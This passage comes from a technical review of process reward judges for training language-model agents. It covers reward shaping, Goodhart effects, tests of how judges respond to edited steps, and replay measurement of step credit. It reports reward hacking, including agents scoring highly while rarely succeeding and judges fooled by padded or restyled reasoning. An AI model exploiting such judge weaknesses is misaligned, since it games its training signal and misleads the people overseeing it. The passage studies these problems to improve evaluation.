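If every final situation has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s_0). For example, an agent searching for a key might pass through potentials of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 and then finish, which sets the potential to 0. Its bonuses are +0.1, 0, +0.3 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. A detour that lowers the potential and then restores it doesn't change this total. Every attempt from the same start receives the same total, so the bonus can't make one policy better than another.

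*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that even a wrong potential Φ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as long as final potentials are zero. A bad Φ does affect the course of learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of its actions' values, so a bad potential has the same effect as bad initial estimates. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added bonus that lacks the potential form may make a worse policy optimal.

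An ordinary judge's score doesn't have this form. The judge gives the list of mice 0.8 for being neat, and no later step subtracts that 0.8. The sum therefore depends on how many such steps the agent takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) draws the same conclusion about Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes the reward function. The theorem doesn't cover their rewards, so bad output from the language model can change which policy is optimal.

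A judge could rate situations instead of steps, and training could use the changes in its ratings as rewards. This protects against rewarding appearances only if the final situation's rating is set to zero. Otherwise, the rewards add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), the final rating minus the initial one, and the agent is still rewarded for ending in a situation that looks good.

The reward in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the potential form. A language model marks which requirements of the task each step establishes, breaks or repairs. A program turns the marks into a potential, which is the share of requirements currently met, with less weight for those that depend on a broken one. The reward is the change in potential, but most of their runs cap it at 0.3 in either direction. In one of their examples, a task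 has four requirements, all met, and a mistake breaks one that two others depend on. With the decay parameter set to 1, the potential falls from 1 to about 0.38. Repairing the break raises it to 0.75, and checking the repaired requirement again brings it back to 1. Without the cap, the three rewards are −0.62, +0.37 and +0.25, which sum to zero. With the cap, they are −0.30, +0.30 and +0.25, so the agent earns 0.25 for breaking the requirement and fixing it again. Chen and colleagues recognise that clipping, discounting and normalisation can each break the identity, and they do not claim that their reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

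Other methods deliberately give up the guarantee. *Tev* (2026) rewards partial progress so that failed attempts no longer all get the same reward, and ensures only that a passing attempt outscores a failing one. As in TARL, a policy that passes less often can therefore earn a higher average reward. A policy that passes 60% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.60, while one that passes 45% of the time and otherwise gets halfway averages 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.73.

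The full guarantee also limits what shaping can do in GRPO. All attempts in a group begin in the same situation, so with γ = 1 and zero final potentials, they all receive the same shaping total, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. A shaping bonus with these properties can therefore affect learning only if training uses the rewards of individual steps. *TACO* (2026) rewards the change in a probe's result between two points of an attempt. It treats the theorem as support for the form of this reward but not as a guarantee, because GRPO's normalisation departs from the theorem's setting.

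### When a wrong ranking does no harm

From any step onwards, the shaping bonuses add up to minus the potential of the situation before that step. The action can't affect this sum, so it is a baseline, and baselines don't change the policy gradient on average. This is the best argument against worrying too much about judges that rank steps badly.

Let h be the history before an action, and let b(h) be an amount that depends only on h. Adding b(h) to the reward of whichever action the agent takes changes the expected update by

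Σ_a π(a|h) · ∇log π(a|h) · b(h) = b(h) · ∇ Σ_a π(a|h) = 0

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 under any policy, so the last sum is always 1 and its gradient is zero. For example, an agent opens a drawer with probability 0.3 and otherwise looks under the doormat, and a single parameter controls the choice. If both actions earn the same bonus b, the bonus pushes the parameter up by 0.7b each time the agent opens the drawer and down by 0.3b each time it looks under the doormat. The average change is 0.3 × 0.7b − 0.7 × 0.3b = 0.

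This cancellation explains why, as Haiyue Zhang points out, a score can misorder steps without changing the expected update. In an easy situation, a judge might give 0.9 to both of two equally useless steps. In a hard situation, it might give 0.5 to a step that raises the chance of success by 0.4, and 0.1 to the alternative. Ranking the steps by score across situations would put the useless ones first. But the expected update depends on the comparison within each situation, which the judge gets right both times. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) applies the same idea to training a reward model. The gap between the scores of a correct and an incorrect step that follow the same history is what matters for the policy.

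The most important limit of the baseline argument is that it covers a judge that is too generous in some situations, but not one that is too generous to some styles. Fluency, confidence and neat structure are properties of the action, so subtracting a baseline doesn't cancel the judge's bias towards them. Suppose the agent can either write a list or look up the item code. If the judge gives the list 0.8 and the lookup 0.2, the update favours the list.

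A second limit applies when scores count towards earlier actions. Suppose a judge gives every step a higher mark once the agent has written a plan, whatever the step is. The increase is a harmless baseline for the later steps, but it is a consequence of the step that writes the plan. If training adds the higher marks to that step's reward, it rewards writing a plan even when the plan is useless. This happens whenever training combines all marks into one total for the attempt, as TARL does. Potential-based shaping avoids it because later changes in potential cancel whatever the plan gained.

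The cancellation also holds only on average over many samples, while a real update uses a few. Setlur and colleagues' useless opening line shows what can happen with so few samples. Subtracting the average of the sampled rewards reduces this sampling noise. GRPO's group average isn't strictly a baseline, because it includes the attempt's own reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that, without the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G attempts. With four attempts, the factor is 0.75, which a developer can offset with the learning rate.

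None of this helps when the score directly picks an action. *PRO-CUA* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate a computer, argues that noise from the judge does less harm in training than in choosing the best of several proposed actions, where one wrong preference can decide what the agent does. That is plausible for random errors, which partly average out over many updates, but a consistent preference for polished steps pushes training in the same direction every time.

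Some judging errors can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs gain probability under policy gradient. In its simplest case, the push on an output is its current probability times its advantage. Suppose a mediocre answer worth 0.5 has a probability of 0.30, the best answer, worth 1, has a probability of 0.02, and everything else is worth 0. The average reward is 0.17, so the push is 0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.099 on the mediocre answer and 0.02 × 0.83 ≈ 0.017 on the best one. The push on the mediocre answer is about six times as large, and the paper proves that a policy can stay stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average reward drops to 0.02. The push on the mediocre answer then becomes slightly negative, and only the best answer still has a positive push.

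This result is mostly bad news for a process judge, because a judge that rewards surface competence tends to make the opposite error, giving middling rewards to common attempts that look good and fail. Shang and colleagues found that rewarding partly correct answers can slow learning when the starting policy produces them much more often than fully correct ones. They also show that a wrong score has little effect at first if the policy almost never produces the output. This guarantee weakens quickly as training continues, because the output must have been even rarer at the start for it to hold. Their proofs cover a simplified policy, a single prompt, exact gradients and rewards for complete outputs, so the same mechanisms may operate in agents, but the proofs don't predict how strongly.

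### When does more optimisation become harmful?

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why success can rise and then fall as training raises a proxy reward. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. Each policy is then a point, the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from a point inside the shape raises both rewards. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow the surface, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

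A rough example is an agent with a limited number of turns. While it has turns to spare, it can search more carefully and write more neatly, so both its success rate and its score improve. Once it uses every turn, it can only use more of them for neater writing by using fewer for searching. Its score then keeps rising while its success rate starts to fall, even though the judge has not changed.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is using random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This was less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small. The percentage can't be applied to language-model judges, because their errors don't point in random directions.

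*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a proxy measure as the goal plus an independent error and examines only the cases with the highest measure. The effect of stricter selection depends on how common very large errors are. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top cases fades, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponentially distributed, stricter selection eventually stops improving the goal. If huge errors are common enough, stricter selection makes the goal worse. For this last case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.9 justifies keeping no fewer than the top 49% of candidates, and that keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

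A high correlation before training is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that training will raise success. But the figures are a rule of thumb for selecting among existing candidates, and training also produces new ones. The rule fits some judges better than others, because a mean score between 0 and 1 can't contain a huge error, whereas a sum of step scores can grow until the agent reaches its step limit.

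El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the error has nothing to do with the goal, which is doubtful if showy steps use up turns. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal, the average goal among cases whose measure exceeds a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The top of the fraction is the covariance between measure and goal, and the bottom is the variance of the measure. In this case, stricter selection raises the goal as long as measure and goal were positively correlated to begin with, even though the correlation among the selected cases falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. They also construct a case in which the largest errors go with the lowest values of the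 goal, and there strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. A judge whose most generous mistakes concern the worst attempts would resemble that second case.

Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule for stopping training before the true reward declines. If the developer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training can continue as long as each unit of movement raises the proxy by more than sin θ times the most that an unobstructed move could. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain falls to half of this maximum. In their experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also fails if the developer underestimates θ. In the shop, a developer can't estimate θ from the judge's scores alone, because the estimate also needs information about how the agent's behaviour affects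 success.

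## What do judges respond to when only style or only substance changes?

A developer can find out which features of a step move the judge's score without running the agent again. The developer takes the record of an attempt, changes one thing in it and has the judge score both versions. The effect of the edit is

ΔR = R(edited) − R(original)

where R is the judge's score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing LLM judges, uses two kinds of edit. Some reverse the right verdict, so a reliable judge should reverse its verdict too. Others, such as paraphrasing or reformatting, leave the quality as it was, and the score should hardly move. A judge has to pass both tests. One that gives every step 0.8 passes all the paraphrase tests, and one that lowers its score after any change at all catches every planted error.

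Edits can separate features that normally occur together. In the invented table of 100 attempts, tidy attempts succeeded more often because the agent had usually understood the order. Tidying the record afterwards doesn't change what the agent understood, so any change in score comes from the tidiness. Edits also let us compare a judge's scores for two versions of the same attempt, where an overall correlation can hide poor judgement. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that a judge's scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

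It is hard to change only the style or only the substance of a text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats a perfect edit of this kind as unattainable and uses approximations written by a language model. *RATE* (2024) points out that a rewrite meant to change one feature may also change the grammar or tone, so it has the model rewrite the text again to reverse the change and uses the result to correct its estimate of the feature's effect. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) restyled research ideas, and two annotators who compared 320 pairs found that 93.1% kept their scientific substance. If each of the remaining pairs lost 0.8 points because its substance had changed, the average score would fall by about 0.055 even if the judge ignored style completely.

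Editing the record of a step changes what the judge reads but not what the agent does, so it can't show whether the step affected the outcome. A developer could edit the record of the hall-shelf inspection to learn whether its neat list of objects raises the score, but would still not know whether the inspection changed the chance of finding the key.

### Removing or changing the problem

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) edited the input to reward models for mathematics. "Causality" in the title refers to whether a solution follows from its problem, not whether a step changes the chance of success.

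They sampled 32 solutions for each problem in four benchmarks and scored them with a small PRM from the Skywork family, using the score of the final step. In some tests they removed the problem statement, replaced it with another problem, or put random numbers into it. In others they deleted the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. The abstract mentions disrupting the flow of reasoning, which the experiments did by deleting steps, not by reordering them.

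Removing the problem changed the scores least, replacing it with another changed them moderately, and altering its numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Among deletions from the solution, removing everything except the final answer changed the scores most, and removing the second half often changed them more than removing the first.

Xu and colleagues show these changes only as plots, but they also report how well the edited scores work for picking the best of several answers. The numbers below are average accuracies over four benchmarks.

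| What the reward model reads | Qwen 7B solver, Skywork 1.5B PRM, best of 16 | Llama 1B solver, Llama 8B PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Problem and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Problem removed | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Second half of solution removed | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Problem swapped | 65.4% | 23.2% |

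For the Llama solver, selection gained 8.2 points with the problem and 6.3 without it, nearly a quarter less, though Xu and colleagues describe the loss from removing the problem as minor. With a swapped problem, selection did worse than no selection.

They conclude that reward models mainly check whether the text is consistent, because a coherent solution keeps its score when the problem is missing and loses it when the problem contradicts the solution. But a careful human marker would do much the same. Solutions usually repeat the numbers they use, so a marker could check the algebra without seeing the problem, and would reject a solution to some other problem. Changing the numbers in the problem leaves a coherent solution to a slightly different problem, which a marker who looked only at the solution would accept. This edit moved the scores more than any other change to the problem, which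 suggests that the PRM does compare the solution with the problem when it has both.

### Rewording a solution or making it wrong

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of edit on the same models. GPT-4o wrote edited versions of solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the errors. Four of the eight edits kept the meaning, while the others made the solution wrong, paired it with a question it didn't match, or removed the question. The table gives the mean change in score.

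| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapped question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserted false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording had little effect on either model's scores. GPT-4o also checked that the reworded solutions kept their meaning, and the researchers inspected by hand the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5. Checking the large changes most closely may have made the models look slightly steadier than they are, but the average score changes are so close to zero that this can hardly explain the result.

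The result doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors". Adding a false assumption to a solution lowered Qwen's score by 0.78, although the text was still fluent. The rewording doesn't test fluency very well either, since GPT-4o's paraphrase of a fluent step is also fluent. A better test would give the models a clumsily written correct solution. The conclusion has more support from a separate experiment, in which a model trained on PRM scores reached high scores while solving almost no problems.

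Skywork's small reaction to false assumptions may partly reflect what that model predicts. Qwen's PRM looks for the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the solution's score. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and they used its score at the last step. In their example, the edit adds an assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the solution then continues unchanged. The edited step is incorrect, but the final answer may still be right. The edit should therefore sharply lower a score that measures correctness, but it need not lower a predicted chance of success as much.

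The paper's text and its table of means give conflicting results for swapped questions. In the text, Skywork reliably penalises them, with changes clustered around −0.8, and Qwen mostly misses them. In the table, Qwen reacts more strongly. It is therefore unclear which model detects swapped questions better, though on the table's figures both react much more to changed numbers. In separate tests, inputs optimised against the PRMs raised the scores of flawed solutions on some models but not on others.

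### Adding steps that say nothing new

Rewording leaves the number of steps unchanged. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) also inserted redundant steps (such as restatements and repeated checks), reordered steps and added confident words such as "clearly". They applied these edits to 4,687 solutions, many with a planted error, and tested five PRMs.

Redundant steps raised the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. They did the same in 38.8% of cases for DeepSeek's PRM, 22.4% for Math-Shepherd and 11.8% for Skywork. Confident words had less effect, raising scores by that much in between 2.8% and 13.9% of cases.

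These results seem to conflict with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that the same Qwen model was steady, but the two papers combine step scores differently. Shihab and colleagues average them, while Tiwari and colleagues use the lowest score for Qwen. If a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, adding two restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average from 0.60 to 0.70 but leaves the minimum at 0.3. A developer can therefore prevent much of this inflation by taking the minimum, without changing the PRM, although the whole score then depends on one step.

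Reordering affected other models more. It raised the score by over 10% in 32.8% of cases for Math-Shepherd and 30.2% for Skywork. For Math-Shepherd, it also reduced the correlation between score and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.23. Some of the score changes may be justified, because annotators who checked 500 edited solutions found that the reasoning still held in only 88.7% of the reordered ones, compared with 96.4% of those with redundant steps. Shihab and colleagues filtered out invalid cases, but people checked only this sample.

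### What changes when the solver uses tools

An agent's step consists of the reasoning it writes, the action it takes and the result that comes back, so a researcher can restyle the reasoning without changing the action or the result. This is harder in mathematics, where the written solution is the work and rewording it always risks changing its substance. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that restyling the reasoning alone made judges 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to wrongly accept failed web tasks.

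Changing the substance of a step is harder in an agent's run than in a mathematical solution. If a researcher edits a tool call in a recorded run, the results recorded after it may no longer be accurate, so the researcher has to rerun the environment. The range of possible mistakes also differs. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that tests of process reward models (PRMs) on general reasoning may not carry over to tool use, where interactions are long, actions follow a fixed structure, and errors can arise at many points and spread.

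A competent step that changes nothing should be labelled neutral. Fan and colleagues found that LLM judges lean towards positive labels and have trouble telling neutral steps from errors.

Newer judges can do well when they have something specific to check. *AgentVidBench* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about videos, and its judge scores each trajectory against a list of milestones. *AgentVidBench* also used artificial trajectories to test whether stating the right answer was enough for a high score. These averaged 0.096, compared with 0.758 for genuine ones, with no overlap between the two sets of scores. The milestones probably help a good deal, and a process judge scoring an open-ended task may not have them.

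### A support desk with planted faults

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) changed only the substance of an agent's attempt and measured which changes a judge noticed. A scripted agent handles refund requests at an artificial support desk. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the money or escalates the case, and replies to the customer. A program makes one edit to this list of actions and reruns it, so the environment produces every recorded result.

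Mohammadi tested 300 faulty runs, 50 for each kind of fault, and 100 clean ones. The judge was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. One version judged the final reply and was given only that reply and the request, while the other was given the whole run and checked each step against the desk's written procedure.

| Fault | Correct refund or escalation still happens? | Flagged from reply alone | Flagged with all steps |
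|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Always | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | Always | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | In half the cases | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | Never | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | Never | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Always | 50% | 18% |
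| None (clean runs) | Always | 33% | 0% |

Overall, the reply-only judge flagged 61.3% of the faulty runs and the step-checking judge flagged 85.7%. But the first figure overstates what the reply-only judge detected. The first four faults leave the reply exactly as it was in the clean run, so that judge can't tell the faulty run from the clean one. It flagged many of these faulty runs because it often objected to refund replies, including 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds. When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge's detection rates on these four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%.

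Mohammadi corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

On this measure, the reply-only judge scored 0.16 and the step-checking judge 0.83. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, shows why the correction matters. When told to check every step, it flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 clean ones, so its discrimination was about zero.

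The two versions of the 14-billion-parameter judge differed in both their input and their task. A second experiment separated the effects of these differences by testing all four combinations, this time with 141 clean runs.

| Judge sees | Judge's task | False alarms on clean runs | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
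| Reply only | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When the judge could not see the agent's steps, it could not detect any fault that left the reply unchanged. When it could see them, what it caught still depended on its instructions. Told to assess only the reply, a judge that saw everything flagged every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. A repeated lookup is a valid call that returns a true result but achieves nothing, so it closely resembles the competent-looking but useless steps this report examines. The judge flagged all 50 repeated lookups when told to compare each step with the procedure, which requires the agent to read the policy at that point.

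Neither version handled invented promises well. In the first experiment, the step-checking judge flagged all 8 replies that promised a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 with other invented sentences. In one run, it checked all six steps, found no problems, and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92, even though the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record.

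The judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs in the first experiment, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be wrong.

The step-checking judge missed real mistakes more often than planted ones. Mohammadi had the same 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 episodes, and a rule-based check found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same experiment. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read as if it had resolved the case. The sample is small, the same model was both agent and judge, and the rules can't detect every fault. Still, these replies are closer than the planted faults to what a policy might learn to write during training.

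The step-checking judge at this desk measured whether each step followed the procedure, so even perfect detection would not show whether a step affected the outcome. Of the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, 125 also left the correct refund or escalation in place, and the judge flagged every one. The script had already fixed the later actions, so reading the policy couldn't have changed them. Checking procedure has value for safety, but a reward based on it would reward an agent for opening the policy page even if the agent then ignored it.

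## How is a step's effect on the outcome measured?

To find out whether a step matters, a researcher needs an agent that can react to what it reads, which Mohammadi's scripted agent could not do. In executed replay, the researcher goes back to the moment before the step, has the agent take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. After many repetitions, the difference in success is called the replay contrast, which is an estimate of the step's causal contribution.

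### The replay procedure

To measure one step of a recorded attempt, Zhang proceeds as follows in *Credit Without Ground Truth*:

1. Restore the environment to the moment just before the step.
2. Take the original action again and let the policy continue until the task ends. Do this at least three times.
3. Return to the same moment and sample actions from the policy until it has produced four that the environment accepts and that differ from the original and from one another. Give up after 300 samples.
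4. Take each of these four alternatives at least three times, again letting the policy continue to the end.
5. Subtract the alternatives' mean success rate from the original action's success rate.

Suppose the original action leads to success in two of its three runs, and the four alternatives succeed in one, none, one and one of their three runs each. The contrast is the difference in success rates, 2/3 − 3/12, or about 0.42. Measuring a single step this way requires 15 continuations, three for each of the five actions.

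The restored environment has to match the original exactly. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark in which models diagnose why an agent failed, re-executes every recorded action from the start and checks that each result is byte-for-byte identical before changing anything. The language model's output doesn't have to match, because replay averages over the model's random choices. But even with random sampling turned off, a hosted model can give different answers to the same input, which Shah attributes to rounding effects that vary with the server's load. Shah therefore reports how often the replayed model chooses the recorded action again. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, because some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone before each rerun.

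### Why rerun the original action?

The original action is worth rerunning, even though the recorded attempt already shows what happened after it. The recorded result also depends on later steps, as the shelf inspection showed, and if it were used, the sign of every contrast would depend on whether the attempt succeeded. No step in a successful attempt could look harmful, because 1 minus the alternatives' success rate can't be negative, and likewise no step in a failed attempt could look helpful.

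The recorded result is also a poor predictor of whether the agent would succeed on another try. Canale and Soulis took 65 successful attempts from a simulated retailer's back office. They restarted each one five times just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and had the agent repeat its original action. In 24 of the 65, the agent succeeded at most three times out of five. They did the same with 78 failures on tasks that the agent usually failed, and in 16 of those it succeeded at least twice.

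Canale and Soulis compare every proposed correction with a placebo, which is a rerun of the agent's original action from the same point. If an agent recovers unaided 20% of the time, a correction that does nothing would appear to raise success by 20 percentage points when compared with the recorded failure. The placebo comparison would show no gain. It also removes any effect of the restart itself.

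### ALFWorld

Zhang took the measurements in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent types commands, reads the results and has at most 50 steps. Its tasks resemble the made-up example of hunting for a spare key. ALFWorld runs on TextWorld, a system for text-based games, and the same commands always lead to the same state. Zhang found no deviation from the recorded states in 20,538 reruns.

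This makes ALFWorld easy to replay, but also much simpler than a web browser or a company's database. Zhang also used small models as agents, recording 50 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B and, for comparison, 28 by Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen failed in 30 of the 43 attempts that Zhang later measured again.

### How much can three runs show?

If an action leads to success with probability p, then n runs in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A researcher can rule out a value of p, at one-sided 95% confidence, when this probability is below 0.05. So n failures in n runs rule out only

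p > 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all of them failures | Success rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 0.632 |
| 8 | above 0.312 |
| 16 | above 0.171 |
| 59 | above 0.050 |

An action that works 60% of the time still fails three times in a row in 6.4% of cases, so three failures can't rule it out.

The four alternatives have 12 runs in total, and 12 failures rule out an average success rate above 0.221. When all 15 runs fail, the contrast is zero, but the step's true contribution could be anywhere from about −0.22 to +0.63.

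Chance also produces nonzero contrasts. Suppose all five actions lead to success 10% of the time, so the step contributes nothing. The contrast is zero only if all 15 runs fail or if the original action and the alternatives happen to succeed at the same rate, which has a combined probability of about 21%. In the other 79% of cases, the step appears to matter. If the only success is a run of the original action, the contrast is +0.33, and if it is a run of an alternative, the contrast is −0.08.

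### How many steps had a measurable effect?

The first version of Zhang's paper, from August 2026, calls a step pivotal if its replay contrast is nonzero, however small.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps at which Zhang tried a replay | 2,034 | 1,082 |
| Steps without four distinct alternatives | 13.1% | 26.8% |
| Steps measured | 1,768 | 792 |
| Measured steps with a nonzero contrast | 30.5% | 38.3% |

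Three runs per action are too few to show that about 30% of Qwen's steps mattered or that the rest did not.

At 1,184 of Qwen's 1,768 measured steps, every run failed after both the original action and the alternatives, so the measured effect was zero. Each of these steps could still have contributed up to 0.63, so Zhang says only that the reruns could not detect an effect. At 86.0% of the measured steps, all reruns of the original action ended the same way. An action that succeeds 10% of the time also gives three identical results in 73% of cases, so this agreement does not show that the outcome was already settled.

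The nonzero contrasts are no more reliable. If every action at every step had led to success just 2.4% of the time, 1 − 0.976^15 = 30.5% of the steps would have had a nonzero contrast by chance. The real success rates certainly varied between steps, so this calculation doesn't prove that the effects were noise, but 2.4% is a realistic rate. When Zhang later reran the original actions at four steps in each of the 30 failed attempts, they led to success 4.1% of the time. Confidence intervals for the August data exclude zero at only 24 of the 1,768 steps.

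Zhang attributes the steps that could not be measured to how concentrated the policy's choices are, not to how capable the model is. If a model nearly always picks the same command, even 300 samples may not yield four others. For Qwen, Zhang confirmed that the excluded steps were those where the policy was most certain. Such steps may still decide the outcome, like opening the bathroom drawer, which the policy does 90% of the time. Excluding them also under-represents confident actions, which a judge that rewards the appearance of competence might overrate.

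The Llama figures are also incomplete, covering 88.3% of the model's steps. All the missing steps come from attempts of 44 steps or more.

### Measuring the same steps twice

The later version of the paper tests replay itself. Zhang picked four steps spread across each of 43 Qwen attempts, 172 steps in total, and kept the original action and the same four alternatives for each. Zhang ran every action 16 times, then repeated the whole measurement with new random seeds. Each set of runs, which Zhang calls a bank, contains 13,760 continuations. If 16 runs per action were enough to measure a step precisely, the two banks would give nearly the same contrasts.

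The table compares several measurements of the 172 steps with the second bank.

| Measurement compared with the second bank | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August data, 3 runs per action | 0.439 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| First bank, 3 of its 16 runs | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| First bank, 8 runs | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| First bank, all 16 runs | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

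Pearson's correlation uses the size of each contrast, so a few large values can dominate it. Spearman's uses only the order of the steps. An invented example with five steps shows how far apart the two can be:

| Step | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

Step 1 has a large measured effect in both banks, but the other four steps rank in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation between the banks is 0.98 and Spearman's is 0.

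Zhang's 0.736 therefore means that the banks broadly agree about which steps have large contrasts, but the order of all 172 steps is unreliable, with a value of only 0.330. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a value below 0.5 as a failure of the ranking, although the 95% interval, from 0.13 to 0.52, extends slightly above 0.5. More runs improved the sizes much more than the order, probably because many steps have such similar contributions that small errors change their order. The order of the 172 steps in the August data had almost no relation to their order in the second bank.

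Replay does better within a single attempt. Zhang correlated the two banks' rankings of the four steps in each attempt and found a median of 0.600. With four steps and no ties, a correlation of 0.6 means that the two rankings have the top two steps in opposite order and the bottom two in opposite order. The median covers only 29 of the 43 attempts, because in the other 14 at least one bank gave all four steps the same contrast, so they couldn't be ranked.

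Counting pairs avoids discarding whole attempts. The 43 attempts contain 258 pairs of steps, and in 108 of these the two steps tied in at least one bank. The banks agreed on which step had contributed more in 103 of the remaining 150 pairs, or 69%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

For individual steps, only 3 of the 172 contrasts in the second bank were distinguishable from zero, and only 1 in the first bank was. This is partly because the test is strict. Zhang computes a separate interval for each of the five actions and then assumes the least favourable value in all of them at once. Suppose the original action succeeds in 8 of 16 runs and the alternatives succeed in none of 64. If all five actions were equally good, the chance that all eight successes would come from the original action is less than one in a million. Yet the step's effect would count as indistinguishable from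 zero, because the test here requires at least 10 successes in 16. The figure of 3 therefore includes only the most extreme cases and probably underestimates how many steps mattered.

The test is lenient in one respect, because both banks use the same four alternatives. Their disagreement therefore reflects only random variation in the continuations. Drawing four new alternatives would probably reduce the agreement further.

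The two banks took 28 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, one bank covering all 1,768 of Qwen's measurable steps would take about 144 hours, for 50 attempts by a small model in a text game.

The average effect of many steps is easier to establish than the effect of any one step. For the 30 failed attempts, Zhang used the first bank to pick the best of the four alternatives at each measured step, and the second bank to measure how often it succeeded. The chosen alternatives succeeded 7.9% of the time and the original actions 4.1%, a difference of 3.75 points (95% interval 0.9 to 7.0). The second bank is essential because picking the alternative with the most successes partly selects for luck, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, so scoring it on the same runs would exaggerate the gain.

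### When does a rerun show cause and effect?

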